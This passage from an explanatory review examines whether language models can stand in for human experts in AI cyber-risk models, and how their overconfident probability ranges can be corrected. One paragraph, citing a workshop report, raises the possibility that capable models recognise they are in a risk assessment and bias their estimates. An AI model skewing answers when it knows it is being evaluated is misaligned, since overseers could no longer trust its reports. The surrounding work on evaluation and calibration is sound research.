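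Multiplying the two medians gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. The two models' rationales included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but differed greatly on how much they would matter. In SaferAI's own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower counts than the human experts. Whether simulated experts give higher or lower counts than human experts therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so a single fixed correction would not work for all of them.

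The third study, by Bamber and colleagues in 2019, had asked climate scientists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. The scientists gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so this replication is the closest to asking for a quantile triple. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human median and Opus 4.1's was closer to it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The published results may have been in the models' training data, but the models evidently did not just repeat them. Increasing the GPT-5.1 panel from 5 to 14 members barely changed the pooled medians or ranges.

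When Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 ice measurements made after the original study, its medians fell by 11 to 28%. The median for 2300 under strong warming, for example, fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The new measurements covered only a few years and were close to the earlier trend. They might justify a lower estimate, but nobody can yet check whether the medians fell by the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that they did.

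### The ransom question

One large disagreement in the second replication came from the wording of a question about the average ransom across all successful attacks. The experts' worksheet gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among them ($550,000). An expert could therefore start from $550,000 or from 30% of that, $165,000, which is the average when victims who pay nothing are included.

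The human experts used the first reading, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel used the second. At the lowest capability level, the first-round medians were $550,000 for the human experts, $180,000 for GPT-5.1 and $175,000 for Opus 4.1. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the amount was conditional on payment, both models' medians at that level rose to $575,000. GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1 still rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, so the different readings did not explain all of its disagreement with the experts.

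Such a mix-up can badly distort a risk model. If an answer of $165,000 already accounts for the 30% payment rate, a model that multiplies by that rate again reduces it to about $50,000.

Comparing the simulated experts with each other would not easily have revealed the problem, because eight of the ten personas, on models from two companies, had chosen the same reading. In one panel, discussion made the problem worse. The only Opus 4.1 persona that had started from $550,000 lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the discussion showed that it was unusually high. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

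Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text the models generate before answering. The cause did not appear in Opus 4.1's written rationales. An evaluator could catch such errors earlier by asking each expert to restate the quantity and show the starting value before giving an estimate.

### Agreement and calibration

Close agreement with human experts does not show that a model's ranges are calibrated, because these studies have no true values to check the ranges against. If an expert and a model both estimate 60% with a range of 50% to 70%, they agree, but neither range contains the true probability if it is 35%.

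The two panels in the malware study disagreed enough to make human estimates an uncertain standard for judging models. Their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, so at least one panel must have had an average error of 8.3 points or more, whatever the true probabilities were. GPT-5.1's closeness to the first panel counts in its favor only if that panel was the more accurate of the two. Human experts are often poorly calibrated even on questions with known answers, as most of the experts in Cooke's data were.

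Agreement can also come from shared sources. The models learned from reports that such experts write and read, and both groups received the same briefing. An error in that material would make their estimates agree more closely but be less accurate. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence.

### Five steps in sequence

Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and an expert's median estimate of each step's success probability is 0.6. The expert gives a 50% range of 0.55 to 0.65, but the expert's usual errors are large enough that the range should be 0.50 to 0.70. The stated range contains the true probability only about 26% of the time.

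The range for the whole attack depends on whether the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, an overestimate at one step often offsets an underestimate at another. The table uses Beta distributions for this case. The errors could also be fully shared, for example because the expert misjudged how useful the AI system is, which would make all five estimates wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. Each quartile for the whole attack is then the product of the corresponding quartiles for the five steps, so the upper quartile is 0.65⁵, or 11.6%.

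| Range for each step | Errors | 25th | 50th | 75th | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 (stated) | Independent | 6.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 2.8 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 (stated) | Shared | 5.0% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 6.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 (correct) | Independent | 4.3% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 5.3 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 (correct) | Shared | 3.1% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 13.7 |

A modeller who accepts the stated ranges and assumes independence gets the range in the first row. If the last row is right, that range is almost five times too narrow and contains the true probability about 12% of the time. Correcting the step ranges but still assuming independence would raise that figure to only about 23%.

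The modeller would also underestimate expected harm by about a third, because it is proportional to the mean probability of a successful attack, which is 7.7% in the first row and 11.8% in the last. The mean is higher in the last row because shared errors make it more likely that all five probabilities are high together.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. SaferAI's sampling captures the dependence that comes from disagreement between experts, since every draw uses one expert for all steps. When five personas hardly disagree, it captures little, and it misses any error they all share. Estimating every step for the same AI capability accounts for some further dependence, but the expert may still misjudge how that capability affects all the steps. The methodology paper acknowledges that its independence assumptions are a simplification. It suggests adding a common cause to the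 model or using copulas (functions that link separate distributions), but its cyber models do not use copulas. A simple check is to run the calculation once with independent errors and once with fully shared errors, and report both results.

### Asking about the outcome directly

Asking experts for the probability that the whole attack succeeds would avoid multiplying the probabilities of its steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* discusses the case for such broader questions. Experts may know from experience how often something works without knowing exactly how it works. A list of steps inevitably leaves out some routes to success. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, and their combined answers would then not describe any real attack.

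SaferAI replies that a broad question forces experts to weigh too many things at once, which also makes their estimates less accurate. Separate steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail and where better defences would help most. SaferAI therefore divides a factor until an expert can reasonably estimate each part, but stops if choosing the parts would add more error than leaving the expert to consider all the routes together. It usually stops where data exist on the outcome of a step but not on how attackers achieve it.

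This reply is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test which method is more accurate. Asking both ways would at least reveal inconsistencies. In the example, an expert who gives each step 60% but the whole attack 20% is contradicting herself, because five equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 72% for the attack to have a 20% chance. Each step is only 12 points below that, so small errors in the steps could explain the difference, but the direct answer could be just as wrong.

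### The workshop's view

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false impression of accuracy. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that helps with one step of an attack is likely to help with others. Modelling this dependence is laborious because the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

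Participants had mixed opinions on simulated experts. Few people understand both AI and the relevant field of risk, and their time is expensive, so participants were keen to find out whether models could replace or support these experts. Some were concerned that the approach is new and lacks empirical validation. Jackson and colleagues consider the existing results promising, but say that calibration against known answers is a key unresolved problem and that disagreement between human panels makes it harder.

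Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the systems that supply the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. More capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if both are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. Several of them work at SaferAI, so their report is not an independent assessment of its method.

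How accurate the estimates need to be depends on their use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough or directional estimates may be enough to decide which defences to improve first, while enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Overly narrow ranges are most dangerous in the second case, because they make the upper bound too low. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions without further validation.

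## Tests of methods for correcting the ranges

A risk modeller who suspects that stated ranges are too narrow needs evidence to decide how much to widen them. Several groups have tested corrections for language models' ranges and probabilities, mostly on quantities other than success rates. The corrections require different data, and some improve one measure of quality while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

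### Conformal widening

Conformal adjustment widens each new range by an amount calculated from errors on cases with known answers. Suppose the evaluator has A's 25th and 75th percentiles for 19 agents whose success rates she has measured. For each agent, she calculates how many points the measured rate lies outside A's range. If the rate lies inside, the score is minus its distance from the nearer end. In order of size, the scores are

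−9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14, 17, 21, 26.

Only six of the 19 rates fell inside ranges that should contain half of them. To get ranges with coverage c from n past cases, she adds the k-th smallest score to both ends, where

k = c × (n + 1), rounded up.

Here k is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the tenth score is 5. If A's range for a twentieth agent is 35 to 65, the corrected range is 30 to 70. A 90% range uses the eighteenth score, 21, and runs from 14 to 86. For a 99% range, k would be 20, so 19 agents are too few.

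The method relies on *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the twenty agents' scores are equally likely. The new agent's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 10 in 20 chance of being no larger than the tenth of the other 19. This holds for any distribution of errors, however bad A's forecasts are. If A's ranges had been too wide, the tenth score would have been negative and the method would have narrowed them.

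The corrected ranges' 50% coverage is an average over possible sets of 19 agents. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The correction also applies to measured rates, so measurement noise makes the ranges wider than the true rates require.

Widening both ends of the range equally doesn't help much if A's estimates are usually too low, but the evaluator can correct each quartile separately. She subtracts the stated 25th percentile from each agent's measured rate, sorts the 19 differences and adds the fifth smallest to the 25th percentile stated for the new agent. By the same argument, the new agent's rate has a 5 in 20 chance of falling below the result. She corrects the median and the 75th percentile the same way, using the tenth and fifteenth smallest differences.

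### Gains and costs

Epstein and colleagues used FermiEval to test the version that extends both ends of the range equally. Coverage came close to the declared level for all three models, and the average Winkler score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The gain was largest at 99% because the models had hardly widened their ranges when asked for more certainty.

Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction by the width of each range, which makes sense if a model states wider ranges where its errors are larger. For each calibration question, they divided the distance between the estimate and the true value by the stated width. They took the k-th smallest ratio as a multiplier q and extended each corrected range q times the stated width on either side of the estimate. Coverage rose from 9–44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and dataset.

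The corrected ranges were very wide. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, so the full width grew by a factor of 4 to 10. A stated 95% range of 45 to 55 would become 30 to 70 with a multiplier of 2, and 0 to 100 with a multiplier of 5, which is useless because it includes every possible success rate.

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but the formula requires at least 19 for a 95% range. With 19 to 38 answers, k selects the largest ratio. Their own groups had at most about 30 answers, so the worst miss in a group determined the width of all its corrected ranges.

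### A much stronger new model

Exchangeability is least plausible for new models, which are the ones evaluators most want forecasts for. If the 19 known agents have success rates between 10 and 60% and the twentieth is much stronger than any of them, its score is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. A may base its forecast on the older agents and state a range that is 20 points too low, and widening that range by 5 points would not be enough. The panels of Lorenz and Fritz were also most miscalibrated for the best CyberGym agent.

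One partial remedy is to have A forecast each past agent using only results published before that agent appeared. The 19 scores then include the errors A makes when a new model beats its predecessors. The correction still fails if the next model improves on its predecessors by more than earlier models did.

### The log-probability heuristic

Epstein and colleagues' second method builds a range from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. It requires little computation and needs no known answers unless the evaluator tunes the temperature. But it has no coverage guarantee and is sensitive to temperature and prompt length. Epstein and colleagues could test it only on GPT-4o-mini, because the other two models' providers did not release enough of these probabilities.

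Conformal widening scored better than the heuristic at every level. GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score (lower is better) was 109.0 with conformal widening and 191.0 with the heuristic at the 99% level, and 20.8 and 33.3 at the 90% level.

The heuristic fails when a model, like A, gives nearly the same answer every time but could easily be wrong.

### Quantiles of stated quantiles

Epstein and colleagues also propose an explanation of overconfidence that would allow a correction without known answers. They assume that a model has inferred a distribution F for the unknown quantity, but that each query gives it access to only a slice of F. The slice starts at a random point and contains a fixed share β of the probability, and the model outputs the slice's quantiles as if they were F's.

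Suppose β is 40%. The slice is then equally likely to start anywhere from the 0th to the 60th percentile of F. A quarter of the slice's probability is 10% of F's, so the stated 25th percentiles are spread evenly between F's 10th and 70th percentiles. A quarter of the way from 10 to 70 is 25, so the 25th percentile of many stated 25th percentiles approaches F's own 25th percentile. Similarly, the stated 75th percentiles are spread evenly between F's 30th and 90th percentiles. Three quarters of the way from 30 to 90 is 75, so their 75th percentile approaches F's own. The result holds for any β, so the evaluator doesn't need to know β.

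Under this theory, a single answer's quartile range contains 20% of F's probability instead of 50%. Quantile averaging would not correct this, because the average stated quartiles would lie near F's 40th and 60th percentiles.

The theory fits the FermiEval results fairly well. If F is calibrated, coverage should equal β times the requested level. A β of 65% predicts coverage of 58%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. But ranges centred on the wrong values could also produce coverage that hardly rises with the requested level. Epstein and colleagues prove that the method recovers F's quantiles under their assumptions, but they report no test of it on real answers.

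The proof assumes that the slices are independent and evenly spread, that they all come from the same F, and that the model calculates their quantiles exactly. The error correlations of up to 0.99 between repeated answers are consistent with independent slices, because errors are measured against the truth and so are correlated whenever F is centred on the wrong value.

The correlations do limit how much the method can achieve. If the answers hardly vary, β must be close to 100% under the theory, so there is almost nothing to correct. If each of A's twenty answers has a range extending 15 points on either side of its median, the method gives a range of 33.5 to 66.5, only 3 points wider than the range from a single answer. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, repeated answers agreed closely, yet the elicited 95% ranges contained as few as 10% of the true coefficients. Most of that overconfidence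 must therefore have been in F itself, which repetition can't correct.

### Letting the data set the width

Zou and Liu tested a method that keeps a model's central estimate but ignores its stated width. The method centres a prior on that estimate and chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable.

For a single success rate, the calculation is short. Suppose A's central estimate is m, and the evaluator measures y with standard error s. If the prior has standard deviation τ, the measurement should differ from m with variance τ² + s². The observed difference is most probable when

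τ² = (y − m)² − s²,

or when τ is zero if the right-hand side is negative. With m = 50, y = 62 and s = 6.3, τ is about 10 points. Combining the prior with the measurement then gives an estimate of about 59%.

But if the measured rate were 55%, the formula would give a width of zero. The evaluator would then be certain that B's rate is exactly 50%, just because one noisy measurement happened to be close to it. Estimating a single width from many success rates would reduce this risk, if A's errors are similar in size for all of them.

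Zou and Liu used the method in regressions with 20 or more observations. On their stress test, where the true coefficients were random, the elicited prior increased the average log-loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happened) by 0.095 compared with a simple prior centred on zero. Using the data to set the prior's width reduced the increase to 0.023. This fourfold reduction depends on which simple prior is used for comparison, because the adjusted prior did no harm compared with a wider one. On three benchmarks where the elicited centres were reasonable, the model's own widths gave predictions 0.5 to 2.5% more accurate.

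The method limited the error from a badly chosen centre but did not produce calibrated ranges. With 20 observations, its 90% ranges for the coefficients contained 60 to 81% of the true values under the elicited widths and 33 to 71% under the widths set by the data. Ranges from simple priors centred on zero contained 89 to 94%. A likely reason for the method's low coverage is that it treats its estimated width as exact.

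Zou and Liu tested a mixture of the elicited prior and a vague one. The mixture shifts weight to whichever prior predicted the data better, and it was safer than a rule that either uses the elicited prior in full or discards it. On 18 outside datasets, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the better of those two choices, while the rule's error was up to 13.9% above it.

The same idea applies to success rates. Suppose A states quartiles of 45%, 50% and 55%, which correspond to a Beta(22, 22) distribution, and the evaluator gives that distribution and a uniform prior equal weight. If B then succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the weight of A's distribution falls from 50% to 15%, and the combined estimate is 79%. Using A's distribution alone would have given an estimate of 57%.

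### Recalibrating with a Beta distribution

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct another model's forecasts. The corrector takes a question and the other model's stated probability, and returns a distribution for the event's probability, built from five Beta distributions. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to indicate how uncertain that forecast is.

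The corrector can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, so both give the event a 60% chance, and a single outcome fits them equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the corrector to match the spread of human forecasts. They used 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and tested on the 1,614 most recent. They also tested on questions from a third platform, Kalshi, which wasn't used in training.

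The table compares Brier scores obtained with two standard corrections. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated probabilities to corrected ones, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
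| Beta corrector | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.228 |

On the main test set, the simple corrections produced most of the improvement. About 83% of the events in that set did not happen, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141, better than either model's stated probabilities. On Kalshi, both simple corrections made the forecasts worse, but the Beta corrector still improved them.

The evidence about widths is weaker. Forecasts with a larger predicted variance had larger errors, whereas the models' stated confidence predicted errors poorly. But the variance of a Beta distribution and the expected Brier score both tend to be largest when the mean is near 50%, so the variance could predict errors without adding any information beyond the mean.

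The human forecasts may also measure something else. On Metaculus they show disagreement between people, and on Polymarket the training used price movements over time, which partly reflect news. The training also depends on the forecasts being good. When Dai and colleagues replaced half of them with random numbers, the Brier score for Claude Sonnet 4 worsened to 0.144, compared with 0.127 after training on outcomes alone.

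For success rates, repeated attempts could replace the human forecasts. Ten successes in ten attempts have a probability of 6.6% under Beta(3, 2) and 1.0% under Beta(30, 20), so success counts from many tasks would show which width fits better.

### Training models to sample from a distribution

If a model's repeated guesses followed the distribution it believed in, their quartiles would match its stated quartiles. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on part of this skill, using prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a normal distribution. They trained each model separately on the exact probabilities of the possible next tokens and on numbers drawn from the distribution. On kinds of distribution left out of the training, each method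 typically reduced the distance between the samples and the requested distribution by a factor of two to four. The clearest drawback was a substantial drop in arithmetic reasoning scores.

These prompts specified the distribution, but A would have to sample from its own beliefs about B's success rate. Baldelli and colleagues say their goal is different from calibrating a model's uncertainty about facts, and none of their tests involved success rates. Even a model that sampled perfectly from its beliefs would give misleading quartiles if those beliefs were wrong.

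### Collapse to a constant forecast

A correction can also remove miscalibration by discarding the forecast. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B carry out simulated household tasks and output a probability of success at every step. They then corrected these forecasts with isotonic regression.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
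|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| After isotonic regression | Below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Based on the step number alone | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The stated forecasts ranked attempts worse than chance because the model tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it gave all the forecasts nearly the same value, about 11%, which was the share of forecasts made during successful attempts. This removed the calibration error, but the corrected forecasts could not separate successes from failures (AUROC 0.498). The Brier score improved greatly, to 0.098, so the problem is visible only when that score is compared with the score of a constant 11% forecast, which is the same.

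A low overall calibration error can also hide large errors at individual steps. When Qwen2.5-32B answered questions by searching for documents, it was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth, though only 15 attempts reached the sixth step. Isotonic regression reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

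Corrected quartile ranges can also collapse to one fixed range for every agent, since such a range can have the right coverage. The evaluator should therefore check that A's corrected ranges have a lower pinball loss on new agents than a fixed range calculated from the 19 known success rates.
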